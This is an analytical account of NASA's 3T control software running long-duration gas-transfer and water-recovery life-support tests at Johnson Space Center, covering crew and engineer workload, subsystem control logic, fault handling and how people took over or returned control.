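The main weakness the developers found was timing. Kortenkamp and colleagues concluded that even this limited application needed a schedule with more exact start and stop times for each activity. Assigning a whole day to storing oxygen is adequate for a large habitat whose air changes slowly, but a day-long slot is less suitable for a burn, which has to fit around a person starting a program and another test that only a person can do.

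### Hours at the console

The gas transfer software ran from October 6, the eighteenth day of the test, until the crew came out on December 19. Kortenkamp and colleagues write that it operated around the clock for 73 straight days with minimal human intervention. That count is two days fewer than the dates allow, possibly because they left out partial days at the beginning and end.

"Straight" may also not be literally true. Packham, the crew's commander, recalls a power cut across all of Johnson Space Center during the test. The backup generators failed to start, and all the life-support systems briefly lost power. Packham does not give a date, so the power cut may have happened before October 6. If it happened later, gas transfer must have stopped, even if the computers running 3T stayed on.

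The developers' main evidence that the software was useful is the time it saved. With one person on each of the two daily eight-hour shifts of earlier tests, the console had taken 2 × 8 × 7 = 112 hours a week. Schreckenghost and colleagues report three kinds of console work with 3T, which add up as follows if incineration runs at its full rate:

| Work | Console time | How often | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
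| Routine operation | 6 to 8 hours a week | Every week | 6 to 8 |
| Incineration | 6 hours each | Every 4 days | 10.5 |
| Planting and harvest | 3 hours each | Every 16 to 24 days | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Total | | | 17.4 to 19.8 |

The total of about 17 to 20 hours is a reduction of more than 80%. Incineration accounts for over half of those hours, but it took place only during parts of the test. In weeks without it, the total would be about 7 to 9 hours. The total includes a harvest and the replanting that followed as one three-hour job, and counting them separately would add about an hour a week.

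The comparison needs care because the figure of 112 hours comes from earlier tests with different equipment, and two of those tests had no plants. Nobody ran the 1997 gas system by hand for a similar period for comparison. The saving also applies to one console in a control room that still had staff around the clock, so the test did not show that a facility could do without them.

The routine hours also may not include all the time that people spent supervising. Control engineers interrupted their other work three or four times a day to check the system, or 21 to 28 times a week. If these checks accounted for all six to eight routine hours, each would have lasted about 17 minutes, which is plausible. If the developers counted the checks separately, the real total was higher. Even doubling the routine hours would leave the weekly total below 30 hours, so the reduction would still be large.

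### What the crew did

Schreckenghost and colleagues presented the software in 1998 as a way to reduce the crew's involvement in ordinary life-support control. The crew did not operate it in the test, because the rules allowed monitoring and control of the gas transfer system only from the control room. Engineers there did the work that a crew would have to do on Mars.

In *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software*, Thronesbery and Schreckenghost (1998) describe their approach as management by exception. The software sounded an alarm in the control room when it detected a condition that needed a person, so the time it saved was engineers' time. The test did not examine whether a crew, with less training in the software and repairs of their own to do, could have supervised it as easily.

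The crew did control some other equipment by computer. Packham describes a false alarm on the last day that cut off the water mid-shower, and then trying to reconfigure the tanks and valves with soapy hands on a computer mouse.

The crew's main work on the equipment was maintenance and repair. Dorais and colleagues put this at an hour and a half per person per day, or 42 hours a week for the whole crew, at least twice the time the table gives for the gas transfer console. Automating the console further would have done little to reduce the maintenance and repair work.

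The crew lived beside the machinery, and the habitat's noise was so constant that they noticed any change in it. Packham writes that they often reported that a pump or motor was beginning to fail long before the control systems registered any effect.

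## Running the water recovery system for more than a year

The water recovery system ran in a laboratory at Johnson Space Center, with no crew living beside it. 3T handled more than 200 sensors and actuators, including pressure gauges, pumps and valves, in four subsystems that cleaned waste water in stages. The water team aimed to produce drinkable water for at least six months, using equipment designed to work in microgravity (Pickering, Wines and colleagues, 2001, *Early Results of an Integrated Water Recovery System Test*).

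Bonasso and colleagues also projected that the new system would use 250 pounds (113 kilograms) of filters, membranes and other consumables a year, compared with about 3,000 pounds (1,360 kilograms) for the system then planned for the International Space Station. They expected it to use half as much power.

### Waste water and water-quality targets

Volunteers supplied the urine and wash water. They showered and washed their hands with a liquid soap of the same composition as the soap intended for the space station. At each collection point they pressed a button, and a computer weighed and recorded the donation before sending it to the feed tank. The team added a prepared solution to represent humidity condensate, the moisture from breath and sweat that a spacecraft collects from its air. *Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003) lists these ingredients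 and the water used to flush urine. Bonasso and colleagues also include laundry water in their diagram of the system.

The same diagram gives the expected quality of the waste water, targets for each stage and, for comparison, typical household tap water:

| | Waste water | After the biological processor | After reverse osmosis or evaporation | After post-processing | Tap water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
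| Ammonium (mg/L) | 800 | 300 | 75 | Below 0.5 | – |
| Organic carbon (mg/L) | 600 | 20 | 3 | Below 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Conductivity (millisiemens) | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | Below 0.01 | 0.15 |
| pH | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | – |
| Bicarbonate (mg/L) | 0 | 500 | 50 | 3 | – |

Conductivity is an indirect measure of dissolved salts, since salty water carries an electric current better than pure water. The biological processor was not expected to change it. Bicarbonate rises there because the bacteria turn organic carbon into carbon dioxide, some of which dissolves. The final target for carbon was less than a third of the tap water figure, and the target for conductivity was less than a fifteenth.

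### The four subsystems

The biological water processor used two groups of bacteria that depended on each other. One group lived in the nitrifier, a set of eight long coiled tubes, and used oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrite and nitrate. The other group lived on pieces of ceramic in a packed bed. It took oxygen from the nitrite and nitrate and used it to break down organic carbon. Water circulated between the nitrifier and the packed bed, and a gas-liquid separator removed the nitrogen and carbon dioxide that the bacteria produced.

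The main control task was to keep the separator about half full. The reverse osmosis unit drew water from it at a constant rate, so the software slowed the processor's feed pump when the level rose and sped it up when the level fell. Automatic shutdowns protected against abnormal pressure in the circulation loop and the nitrifier tubes. The tubes were only an eighth of an inch (about 3 millimetres) wide inside, and bacterial growth later clogged them so often that the team added a scheduler to clear them.

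NASA engineers later compared this processor with a successor. In *Results of the Alternative Water Processor Test*, Meyer, Pensinger and colleagues (2016) report that the earlier processor removed 75% of the ammonium and 90% of the organic carbon. The targets in the table correspond to removing about 63% and 97%, so the processor did better than planned on ammonium and worse on carbon. If the waste water contained as much organic carbon as expected, about 60 milligrams per litre remained after treatment, compared with a target of 20.

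The water team was not satisfied even with the ammonium result. *Membrane Bioreactor for the Treatment of Simulated Wastewater* (2002), by Morse, Jackson and colleagues including Pickering, lists low ammonia conversion and heavy maintenance as problems with the tubes. The reverse osmosis unit had to remove the remaining ammonia, which shortened the unit's life. The researchers were already working on a replacement for the nitrifier.

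The reverse osmosis unit ran in a cycle, described by Biswas and colleagues, that typically took four and a half hours. In the primary phase, the unit drew in water and circulated it through a long outer loop of pipe, while cleaned water passed through the membranes. Once the remaining brine reached a preset concentration, the unit switched to a smaller inner loop. The brine moved faster there and pressed harder against the membranes, which kept up the output of clean water. When the brine became too concentrated for this to work well, the unit purged it to the air evaporation system and drew in a new batch.

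Particles also collected on the membranes. To remove them, the unit periodically ran the water backwards through the inner loop, a step the engineers called a slough. This subsystem had shutdowns for back pressure on the membranes, the conductivity of the cleaned water and loss of pressure in the loops. The software also checked that the recirculation pump did not start before the feed pump.

About 85% of the water passed through the membranes, and the other 15% left as brine. If the system had treated 111 litres a day, as the recycling equipment did in the 1997 test, discarding the brine would have wasted nearly 17 litres a day. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a system with the same split that recovers 99% of its water by evaporating the brine.

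The air evaporation system worked in batches. Brine flowed into a reservoir and soaked into a wick. When the level reached the second switch in the reservoir, the software started the subsystem, which blew hot air across the wick. The water evaporated, leaving its salts behind, and a heat exchanger cooled the damp air so that clean water condensed into a tank. When the lowest switch read dry, the subsystem went into standby until the next batch. The subsystem shut down if it overheated or if the heat exchanger lost coolant.

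A wick typically lasted 45 days. When the conductivity of the condensed water showed that the wick was spent, engineers started a drying procedure before replacing it.

The post-processing system removed the remaining traces of contamination. Resin in its ion exchange beds captured dissolved ions, and its ultraviolet lamps broke down organic matter. The software monitored the inlet pressure. When the pressure showed that water was arriving, the software started an oxygen concentrator and switched on more or fewer lamps depending on the measured organic carbon. When the pressure dropped, it turned everything off. Overheated lamps could trigger a shutdown, as could high conductivity in the output, which meant that the resin was used up.

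### Four loosely coupled agents

The water system needed a planner less than the 1997 gas transfer system did, because its subsystems competed less for the same resources. Water moved mostly in one direction, and the separator, brine reservoir and condensate tank absorbed short-term differences in flow.

Bonasso and colleagues therefore treated the subsystems as four "loosely coupled agents". Each reacted mainly to its own inputs and water quality, with only a few links to the others:

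- The evaporation system supplied condensate to post-processing when reverse osmosis was not sending water there.
- The reverse osmosis unit checked that the separator held enough water to draw on.
- Post-processing could start when the pumps and valves upstream indicated flow, even if its inlet pressure was too low to show it.
- When the ion exchange beds were exhausted, the reverse osmosis and evaporation systems returned their water to the feed tank.

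With this arrangement, the developers did not need a central plan for routine operation. Engineers chose the overall configuration, and the subsystems adjusted to one another through the water itself. However, some procedures, such as the one for the condensate pump, needed extra methods as a result.

The sequencer could not look ahead, but this mattered little in the test because volunteers and prepared solutions kept the feed tank supplied. Bonasso and colleagues expected that a complete habitat, with several such systems working together, would need a planner.

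### What happened when reverse osmosis stopped

The reverse osmosis unit drew water from one of the other three subsystems and supplied the other two, so its failure affected all three. Bonasso and colleagues describe what happened after high pressure triggered the unit's automatic shutdown.

Post-processing lost its main supply, so the evaporation system pumped condensate to post-processing, as it did during any pause in reverse osmosis. This kept post-processing running until the condensate tank was empty. The inlet pressure then fell, and the software turned off the lamps and the oxygen concentrator. The evaporation system was receiving no new brine, so it finished its batch and also went into standby.

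Nothing was drawing water from the gas-liquid separator upstream, so its water level began to rise. The software slowed the feed pump to compensate, just as it did for small changes in normal operation. The level kept rising until the software had slowed the pump to a stop. New waste water no longer entered the biological processor, although its separate recirculation pump could still move water past the bacteria.

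The system didn't need a procedure to detect that reverse osmosis had failed and shut down the other three subsystems in the right order. The same rules would have had this result if the unit had stopped for another reason, including one no programmer had foreseen. The rules also took effect gradually, so a short stoppage might end before post-processing had used up the condensate.

The chain worked only while the controls were running, so it gave no protection when faulty network data stopped the sequencer.

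For planned work, the staff could use the user interface to set which neighbouring subsystems were available to each subsystem. When engineers changed the evaporation wick, the reverse osmosis unit sent its brine to an overflow tank, and the staff could later have the brine pumped back for treatment. If post-processing was out of service, the reverse osmosis and evaporation systems sent their water to the feed tank or the drain, depending on the test.

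### Five test points

The water team divided the test into "test points", each with a different configuration. A "person" in this context meant one person's share of waste water:

| Load | Hours of operation a day | Where the condensate went |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 24 | Post-processing |
| Two people | 24 | Back to the feed tank |
| Four people | 24 | Back to the feed tank |
| Two people | 18 | Post-processing |
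| Two people | 18 | Back to the feed tank |

The 18-hour schedule left six hours a day for maintenance, so the equipment had to work a third faster to treat the same amount of waste water. A four-person load doubled the required rate. In these more demanding configurations, the reverse osmosis unit returned some of its cleaned water to the feed tank during the saltiest parts of its cycle.

Returning the condensate reduced the load on the ion exchange beds but increased it on the biological processor and the reverse osmosis unit. If only 85% of the water went forward on each pass, those two units had to treat about 1.18 litres (1 ÷ 0.85) for every litre of product.

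Water passed through three ion exchange beds. Each test point lasted until "breakthrough", the engineers' term for organic carbon rising above a set limit in the water leaving the last bed. The length of a test point therefore measured how long the beds lasted, which is relevant to the projected saving in supplies.

The test points are harder to compare than they appear in the table. For example, the first two configurations differed only in where the condensate went, but the membranes and other equipment had aged between the tests. A difference in how long the beds lasted could therefore have come from the configuration, the equipment's condition or both.

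The first test point began in January 2001. The team had expected each of the five test points to last 30 to 40 days, for a total of five to seven months, close to the test's stated aim of six. The beds lasted much longer than expected, and a single test point looked likely to take three months, which would have stretched the series to well over a year. So the team cut the beds to a third of their original size and restarted the first test point in March.

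The last bed of the final test point broke through on December 25, 2001. The five test points took 269 to 299 days in total, an average of 54 to 60 days each, depending on which day in March the test restarted. If bed life had shrunk in proportion to bed size, a three-month test point would have taken about one month. Returning the condensate probably made the beds last longer in three of the configurations, and stoppages and changes between test points also took time.

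The equipment ran for more than six months, but it produced drinkable water for only part of that time. Each test point continued until the water no longer met the standard, and the system also rejected water during temporary increases in organic carbon.

From January to mid-April 2002, the system ran in its first configuration for a Texas Tech University study of antibiotics. Astronauts may take antibiotics, some of which would end up in their urine and reach the bacteria that treat it. *Fate and effect of amoxicillin in space and terrestrial water reclamation systems* reports that the biological treatment easily removed amoxicillin, and that post-processing could remove it too. The low doses did not impair treatment, though concentrations above 10 milligrams per litre might. The bacteria were resistant to amoxicillin before the experiment, which may partly explain why they tolerated it.

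### Changing procedures during the test

The control engineers revised the software throughout the test, often without stopping the equipment. The sequencer looked up a RAP each time a task required one, so an engineer could store a new version while the old one was still running. Engineers could also change setpoints and warning levels while the system ran.

At first, the procedure for the condensate pump was to send condensate to post-processing whenever reverse osmosis was not sending water there. The engineers then added a rule to pump when the condensate tank was full, so that it would not overflow, and another to hold the condensate back when the conductivity of the final product was too high. They later changed the full-tank rule for test points that returned condensate to the feed tank.

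A faulty revision could have damaged working equipment, so the engineers first tried new RAPs on simulated hardware in their own laboratory. After the first month, they also discussed every change with the water team at a weekly meeting before installing it.

In a 2001 paper, Kortenkamp and colleagues were more critical of the software's flexibility, writing that even small changes to the equipment or its goals required significant and expensive recoding. Routine sensor recalibration meant stopping the software, editing values by hand and restarting it. Bonasso and Kortenkamp worked on both this paper and the later account of the test, which describes recalibration as restarting one subsystem's skills for a few seconds.

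The two descriptions are compatible. Installing a change could be quick, but someone who understood both the equipment and the code still had to write it. The 2001 paper also argued for software that could learn and adapt by itself, which was a reason to emphasise how much work it took to program by hand.

### Estimating organic carbon in rejected water

One new RAP corrected a calculation that became less accurate as the equipment aged. The post-processing system measured the organic carbon in its output and weighed the product tank to find out how much water had entered. From these readings, its skills calculated an average for all the water collected, which amounts to:

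average = (C₁V₁ + C₂V₂ + …) ÷ (V₁ + V₂ + …)

Each *C* is a carbon reading, and each *V* is the volume of water added to the tank at that reading. The skills compared the average with an allowed value.

When a single carbon reading was too high, the system sent the water back to the feed tank until the readings improved. No water entered the product tank during that time, so every new *V* was zero and the average stopped changing. This caused little trouble early in the test, when high readings were rare and brief. As the wicks and membranes wore out, the system rejected water more often and for longer, so the average left out more and more of the poor water.

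The engineers needed to know how much water would have reached the tank if the system had not rejected it. They could work this out from the flow leaving the reverse osmosis and evaporation systems:

estimated volume = (reverse osmosis flow + evaporation flow) × time

The post-processing skills could not use this formula because they ran on a different computer rack from the reverse osmosis skills and had no access to the flow readings. The engineers put the calculation in the sequencer, which received data from all the subsystems. During a rejection, the sequencer kept updating the average with the estimated volumes. When the average fell below the allowed value, the sequencer directed water to the product tank again and sent the post-processing skills the updated figures to continue from.

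An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the tank holds 90 litres with an average of 0.3 milligrams of carbon per litre, and the allowed average is 0.5. The system then rejects 30 litres at 1.5. The old calculation stays at 0.3, but the new one rises to 0.6:

(90 × 0.3 + 30 × 1.5) ÷ (90 + 30) = 0.6

If the water then returns to 0.3, another 60 litres bring the average down to 0.5, and the sequencer can send water to the tank again soon afterwards. The water already in the tank stays at 0.3 throughout. The new average includes water the system produced that nobody would drink, so it better measures how well the equipment was working.

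The estimate was only as good as the flow readings, and some of the flow meters deteriorated during the test.

### How often to clean the membranes

The engineers also had to work out how often to slough the reverse osmosis membranes. Meyer and colleagues report that fouling was a notable problem in this test. Fouled membranes let less water through and held back less of the dissolved material, so the water was of lower quality.

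At first, the software cleaned the membranes after every eight cycles, or 36 hours of processing. As the test went on, the quality of the treated water tended to drop towards the end of the last two cycles, which suggested that eight was too many. After more than a week and a half of trials, the team settled on four cycles, or 18 hours, which kept the quality consistently high.

The trials took so long because the equipment was slow. It completed 56 cycles in ten and a half days of continuous operation, enough for only seven cleanings at the original interval or fourteen at the new one. The team had to wait through several complete intervals to tell a real improvement from ordinary variation.

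The engineer responsible for reverse osmosis needed to compare water quality with the number of cleanings, but the data logs often missed cleanings. The skills broadcast their readings every 15 seconds, but the logs recorded them only every five minutes to keep the amount of data manageable. A cleaning took at most four minutes, so at least one in five would fall entirely between two log entries.

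The sequencer kept its own record of procedures, but finding the cleanings there meant searching through days of entries, so the control engineers added a detector to the reverse osmosis display program. During a cleaning, the recirculation pump ran in reverse at a third of its normal speed. The detector checked the 15-second data for this pattern and added a yes-or-no entry to the five-minute log.

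The detector remained useful after the team settled on four cycles, because a new membrane or a test point that recycled a different amount of water could change the best interval. The engineers had to find a new interval as often as once a month.

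## Why engineers took back control

Resetting the cleaning interval for the membranes was one of many jobs that 3T left to people. In their 1998 account of the 91-day test, Schreckenghost and colleagues wrote that people stepped in only in exceptional or novel situations. A year later, Schreckenghost, in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, gave a longer list of situations from the same test in which users had needed to take over:

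- uncontrollable events and novel operations
- unavailable instruments
- safety
- tactics that the user preferred

Only uncontrollable events and novel operations fit the 1998 description. The rest could arise on an ordinary day when nothing had broken.

An instrument could be unavailable because someone was calibrating or repairing it. For example, when a technician checks an oxygen sensor against a gas of known composition, the sensor is no longer measuring the air in the chamber. Software that kept using its readings would add or remove gas to correct a change that had not happened.

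In the clearest safety case, the software could not inject carbon dioxide into the wheat chamber while people were working there. The planner scheduled that work, so the pause in injection did not depend on someone noticing a danger.

User preference is the least documented reason. Schreckenghost mentions that users could specify which instruments the software should use, so engineers may have trusted some sensors more than others. Kortenkamp and colleagues described a similar problem in 2001, writing that the control software ran into trouble when it met a situation nobody had coded for or when its operators wanted behaviour the program did not contain. Better fault detection would not help in the second case, since the equipment may be working exactly as programmed.

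### Routine work by hand

Schreckenghost and colleagues published another list in 2002, covering both the gas transfer and water recovery software. It includes four routine jobs they had found hard to automate: calibrating sensors, reconnecting data links, transferring logs and tuning the control strategies.

Engineers had to decide when to calibrate the sensors and then do the calibration, and the timing was reportedly not easy to judge. A drifting sensor can give software wrong readings without causing any alarm. If a pressure gauge reads 5% too low, a controller raises the true pressure until the gauge shows the setpoint, and the display looks normal. Someone has to compare the gauge with an independent measurement to find the error.

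The data links caused problems mainly during incineration. Reconnecting them took up some of the console time for each burn, but the developers did not publish how much.

Staff also copied data logs from the control computers to a central archive three times a week, because the custom connections between the machines could not do it automatically. The 2002 paper does not identify the test. At that rate, a year-long test would need about 150 transfers. The copying took staff time but did not interrupt control.

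To tune the system, engineers temporarily suspended an automatic strategy and entered revised commands by hand. Schreckenghost and colleagues explain that these were the first long-term tests of biological air and water recovery, so nobody knew the best settings beforehand. A second test of the same equipment might have needed less tuning, but it would still have needed some, as the membrane-cleaning interval showed.

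Biswas and colleagues also list filter changes as manual work, and staff had to replace the evaporation system's wick. In these cases the software could prepare the equipment or redirect the water, but it could not replace the parts.

### Breakdowns in the water test

The 2002 paper also lists anomalies that people had to handle: computer failures, network problems, data acquisition faults and unexpected behaviour by the plants and microbes. It calls these infrequent but gives no numbers.

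Bonasso and colleagues report that during the water test, hardware failures halted the system about 25 times and the facility lost power five or six times. Over 12 to 16 months, these roughly 30 stoppages average one every 12 to 16 days. The total excludes routine maintenance and the faulty network data that stopped the sequencer about every six weeks.

Some breakdowns were easy to identify. The main feed pump of the reverse osmosis unit failed and stopped the test. Disk and memory faults in the control computers were also easy to find and repair, although the team had to replace almost every computer at some point.

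Gradual wear was harder to diagnose. Pressure sensors, flow meters, a dew point sensor and the evaporation system's blower all deteriorated over several months, with intermittent symptoms. At first, neither the water team nor the control engineers had enough experience to tell a hardware fault from a software fault. The control engineers had few tools for capturing brief events, so they added code to trace each problem and studied the results. After about six months, they knew how each subsystem normally behaved and could find causes more easily. The count of 25 halts includes this work only if the fault eventually stopped the system.

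### Causes and responses

Schreckenghost's four situations leave out work that the software had no way to do, such as replacing a filter or starting a separate program. With this reason added, most of the reported interventions fit in one table. In the table, "Event" covers uncontrollable and novel events, including breakdowns.

| Reason | Cause | Test | Who noticed | What people did | Automated later? |
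|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Wheat short of nutrients | 1997 | Not reported | Planted extra wheat and adjusted nutrients | Not reported |
| Event | Bacteria clogging tubes | Water recovery | Laboratory staff | Raised the airflow through each tube | Yes, but some tubes later needed manual help |
| Event | Failed or worn hardware | Water recovery | Varied | Traced the fault, then repaired or replaced parts | Only part of the restart |
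| Event | Power loss | Water recovery | Often staff arriving in the morning | Restarted equipment and revived bacteria | Only part of the restart |
| Event | Computer or network fault | Both | Varied | Replaced computers or restarted software | Only a protective response to lost communication |
| Instrument | Sensor drift | Both | Engineers | Recalibrated the sensor | No |
| Safety | People in the wheat chamber | 1997 | Known from the plan | Planted or harvested while gas transfer paused | The planner already signalled the pause |
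| Preference | Control strategy needed tuning | Both | Engineers | Suspended the strategy and entered new commands | No |
| No means | Incinerator data disconnected | 1997 | Known from the burn schedule | Started the program and reconnected its data | No |
| No means | Logs needed archiving | Not stated | Known from the routine | Copied them three times a week | No |
| No means | Spent evaporation wick | Water recovery | Engineers, from conductivity readings | Started the drying procedure and replaced the wick | No |

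Some cases could fit more than one reason. A worn flow meter, for instance, is both a hardware failure and an unavailable instrument. The reason can also change over time, as it did with the clogged tubes.

### Wheat that ran short of nutrients

Growing wheat of four ages kept the oxygen supply steady but made the plants harder to feed. Their roots took nutrients from water circulating in two separate systems, one supplied with standard salts and the other with salts recovered from waste plant matter. Wheat of every age grew in both systems, so each solution had to suit seedlings and plants close to harvest at the same time.

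According to Barta, the first crops took up too much potassium and phosphorus, which left later crops short. The shortage affected their growth, yield and resistance to disease, and a *Fusarium* fungus infected some of the weakened plants. Barta calls the nutrient management inadequate. Barta and Henderson likewise found that staged crops needed closer attention to the nutrient solution than a single crop.

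Schreckenghost and colleagues give "nutrient leaching" as the cause. They report that people had to plant extra crops and adjust the nutrient balance by hand because wheat was lost. Biswas and colleagues repeat this explanation in almost the same words, but the papers share authors, so this adds little support.

Leaching usually means that water has washed nutrients out of a material such as soil. Barta instead describes older plants absorbing nutrients that younger ones would need. Barta's explanation is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and Barta studied the crop. In both accounts, some of the wheat lacked nutrients.

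The recycled salts were probably not to blame. The side of the chamber that used them averaged 2.03 kilograms of grain per square metre, compared with 1.87 on the side with standard salts.

None of the accounts gives the date of the loss or the number of plants. Barta's harvest data include wheat sown on October 2, 7 and 21, although the plan called for roughly 20 days between plantings. One of these sowings may have been the extra planting, but another change to the schedule could also explain the dates.

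3T's main job in this test was gas transfer, and its developers do not list nutrient control among its tasks, so the nutrient shortage is poor evidence of a software mistake. The shortage could still have affected 3T's work, because weak plants take up less carbon dioxide and give off less oxygen. A controller holding carbon dioxide at a setpoint would then inject less of it. The concentration in the chamber could look normal even as the crop declined, so the falling injection rate would be a better sign of trouble.

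### The tube-clearing scheduler

Engineers handed a manual job over to 3T because tubes in the biological water processor clogged. The bacteria grew as a film inside the nitrifier tubes. Morse, Jackson and colleagues say each tube was 200 feet (61 metres) long, while Bonasso and colleagues say 300 feet (91 metres).

As the film thickened, it left less room for water and air. A little growth could make a large difference in a tube only 3 millimetres wide. For a steady flow of water through a round tube, the pressure needed to maintain the flow is proportional to 1 ÷ diameter⁴. Narrowing the tube by a tenth therefore raises the required pressure by about half:

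(1 ÷ 0.9)⁴ ≈ 1.5

The real tubes also carried air, so this is only a rough guide.

When one tube clogged, more water flowed through the others, and the higher pressure could tear healthy film from their walls. The processor then had fewer bacteria to treat the ammonia.

Staff prevented clogs by turning the airflow through a tube up to maximum for several minutes, until the pressure returned to normal. The air stripped away some of the film. As the film matured, the tubes needed clearing more often, and staff had to come in at night and on weekends. Several times someone forgot or arrived late and a tube clogged, and eventually the staff could not keep up.

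About halfway through the test, the engineer responsible for the processor asked the control team whether 3T's top tier could do the job. The control engineers wrote a scheduler that followed the same routine every hour:

1. It compared the pressure in each tube with a maximum that the staff had set for that tube.
2. It ranked the tubes by this difference and by the time since their last clearing.
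3. It started a new RAP that raised the airflow for a set period.

Staff had watched the pressure and stopped when it fell, whereas the RAP stopped after a set time. If the pressure stayed high, the scheduler could select the same tube again at a later check. Staff could also adjust the scheduler without rewriting it by changing a tube's maximum pressure from a display.

The water engineers wanted to watch the new procedure during its first uses, so the control engineers made the sequencer send a message whenever a clearing took place. The message included equipment readings and also went to the engineers by email.

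Toward the end of the final test point, 3T was clearing one of the eight tubes every hour, day and night, so each tube was cleared every eight hours on average. At that rate, 128 of the 168 clearings in a week, or about three-quarters, would fall outside a 40-hour working week. Doing them all by hand would have required a night and weekend shift just for the tubes.

Eventually, even hourly clearing was not enough. In a few tubes, the air no longer brought the pressure down, so staff periodically cleaned a filter and released pressure through hand-operated valves along the tubes. 3T had the pumps and sensors needed for the work people had done earlier, but no procedure for it. It could not operate the manual valves, so new code alone would not have solved the problem.

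Bonasso and colleagues call the scheduler their best success with artificial intelligence in the project. They say that without it, the water team could not have kept the processor working after the first half of the test. There was no comparable run without the scheduler, but the claim is plausible because the staff had already fallen behind. The scheduler's success is weaker evidence for 3T's planner, because the developers considered this a simple scheduling problem, and ranking eight tubes once an hour requires much less foresight than planning a season of crops and incinerations.

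The 2002 and 2005 papers mention only that clogs required a manual procedure. Someone who read only these papers would think people performed that procedure throughout the test.

### Alarms, checks and choices

In all four of Schreckenghost's situations, users initiated the intervention. The software could also prompt people to act, for example with an alarm in the 1997 control room or the warning that accompanied a nitrifier tube's automatic shutdown in the water test.

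Engineers chose to intervene when they tuned the system, used an instrument they preferred, or cleared a tube before its pressure triggered the shutdown. They also visited the laboratory at night to try to prevent later alarms, so a count of alarms would leave out every visit that succeeded.

People also discovered failures that had not set off an alarm. At first, the main fault the remote displays could detect in the water test was a lost connection to the skill managers, so engineers had to find many other problems during their regular checks.

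The published totals do not separate faults that set off an alarm from faults that someone happened to find during a check. The 25 hardware halts could include pumps that the software stopped correctly, pumps that staff found broken and equipment that engineers shut down as a precaution. An alarm followed by a successful repair is evidence that fault detection worked, even though the software could not fix the problem itself, while a fault found by chance is evidence of a gap in detection.

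### Gaps in the intervention record

The developers did not publish a complete log of interventions for either test. They gave an approximate count of halts in the water test, but did not break it down by subsystem or say how long each halt lasted. For 1997, they published weekly console hours and the time required for incineration, planting and harvest, but not the number of alarms or manual takeovers. The published records are therefore not enough to calculate how long a typical intervention lasted, or how much of the work another procedure might have saved.

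The developers also do not report how many interventions were missed. The late tube clearings show that some were, but "a number of occasions" does not tell readers how many. Nor do the developers report how often people intervened needlessly, for example by answering a false alarm or suspending a procedure that would have recovered by itself. Without both figures, readers cannot tell how well people judged when to take over.

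Campbell and colleagues' report on the water test covers the performance of the water-treatment subsystems. Bonasso and colleagues offered the data logs for the entire test to anyone who asked. These logs held more detailed evidence about the controls, with sensor readings and the commands sent to devices. A researcher could use them to date many of the stoppages and measure how long they lasted.

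The logs would be less useful for finding out why someone intervened. They recorded commands to powered devices, so if someone opened a hand valve, the logs would show only the effect on the readings. During the water test, members of the control team commonly used phone and email to tell one another about manual actions, and some of the reasons may have appeared only in those calls and emails.

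## Handing control to a person and taking it back

An engineer who stepped in often needed to control only one gas, pump or subsystem, while the rest of the equipment had to keep running. The developers' general rule was to design software that could run entirely on its own, then reduce its autonomy one tier at a time, starting at the top. Dorais and colleagues write that a person could replace any tier of the 1997 gas transfer software. An engineer could take over from the planner by choosing the control strategy, or from the sequencer by putting the control actions in order. Schreckenghost adds that users could switch on individual skills to operate the hardware.

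This design also let the team install the software in stages. They could connect the skills first and direct them by hand until the upper tiers were ready.

### Taking over part of the system

An engineer could switch each task between manual and automatic control while the software ran. To try a new way of moving oxygen, for example, an engineer could turn off automatic control of oxygen, reroute the gas and later turn automatic control back on. 3T kept controlling carbon dioxide in the meantime.

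Manual commands still passed through 3T, which did not overwrite them while manual control was on. Without that rule, the engineer and the software could have worked against each other. For example, if the engineer had stopped removing oxygen from the wheat chamber, the concentration would have risen above its setpoint, and the automatic procedure would have started removing oxygen again.

Schreckenghost and colleagues write that engineers could suspend a single procedure, all automatic commands to a subsystem, or anything in between. Suspending less keeps more of the automation, but the engineer has to know which procedures will interfere with the work. Suspending all automatic commands to a subsystem avoids that problem, but the engineer then has to do everything its procedures did, which in the biological water processor included keeping the gas-liquid separator about half full.

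Monitoring ran separately from control, so cautions and warnings continued when a task was under manual control. Otherwise, someone concentrating on one valve might miss a dangerous reading elsewhere. When people changed the equipment, monitoring also updated 3T's record of it if a sensor detected the change.

Sometimes the engineer could change a setpoint or warning limit instead of taking over. To reduce the oxygen in a chamber, for example, the engineer could lower the setpoint and let the software operate the valves. However, a new limit stayed in force until someone changed it again.

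### Commands at three levels

For the water recovery test, the control engineers gave the test engineers the same command displays that they had used to test their own code. Bonasso and colleagues say these mattered most while the team was installing and testing the hardware, and in the first three months of 2001. The displays offered commands at three levels:

| Level | Example | What 3T still did |
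|---|---|---|
| Device | Turn one valve | Checked its position, sent the signal and waited for confirmation |
| Procedure | Purge the reverse osmosis unit | Chose and ordered the steps |
| Subsystem | Run the biological processor by itself | Controlled everything inside the subsystem |

Device commands gave the engineer the most freedom but also left the engineer to put the steps in the right order. An engineer purging the reverse osmosis unit with device commands, for example, had to remember to relieve the downstream pressure before moving the process valve. A procedure command was therefore safer when a suitable procedure existed, and device commands were more useful for faults and experiments without one.

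### Keeping carbon dioxide away from people

An interlock prevents an action while a certain condition holds. The published example from the gas transfer software is an interlock that paused carbon dioxide injection while people were in the wheat chamber.

The interlock removed one source of danger before anyone went in, so their safety did not depend on a sensor detecting a build-up in time, as it would have with an automatic shutdown.

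The pause probably did the wheat little harm. The crop took up only slightly more carbon dioxide than one person breathes out, so one or two people working in the chamber would have roughly replaced the suspended supply.

If the plan was 3T's only source of information about these visits, an unscheduled visitor would have had no protection unless an engineer suspended the injection by hand. A door switch could detect unscheduled visits, but it could fail or miss someone who stayed inside after the door closed.

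### Purging a tube by hand

When staff purged the nitrifier tubes by hand, the pressure often fell far enough to trigger an automatic shutdown in the biological processor. The shutdown was still necessary at other times, because low pressure can also mean a leak or a failed pump. The control engineers changed the shutdown procedure so that staff could purge a tube without setting it off:

1. A staff member selected "Purge By Staff" on the main display. This stored a marker, or flag, in the sequencer's memory and started a 20-minute timer.
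2. If the pressure fell too low, the shutdown procedure checked for the flag.
3. If the flag was there, the procedure issued its usual warning but took no action. If not, it shut the equipment down.
4. After 20 minutes, the timer removed the flag.

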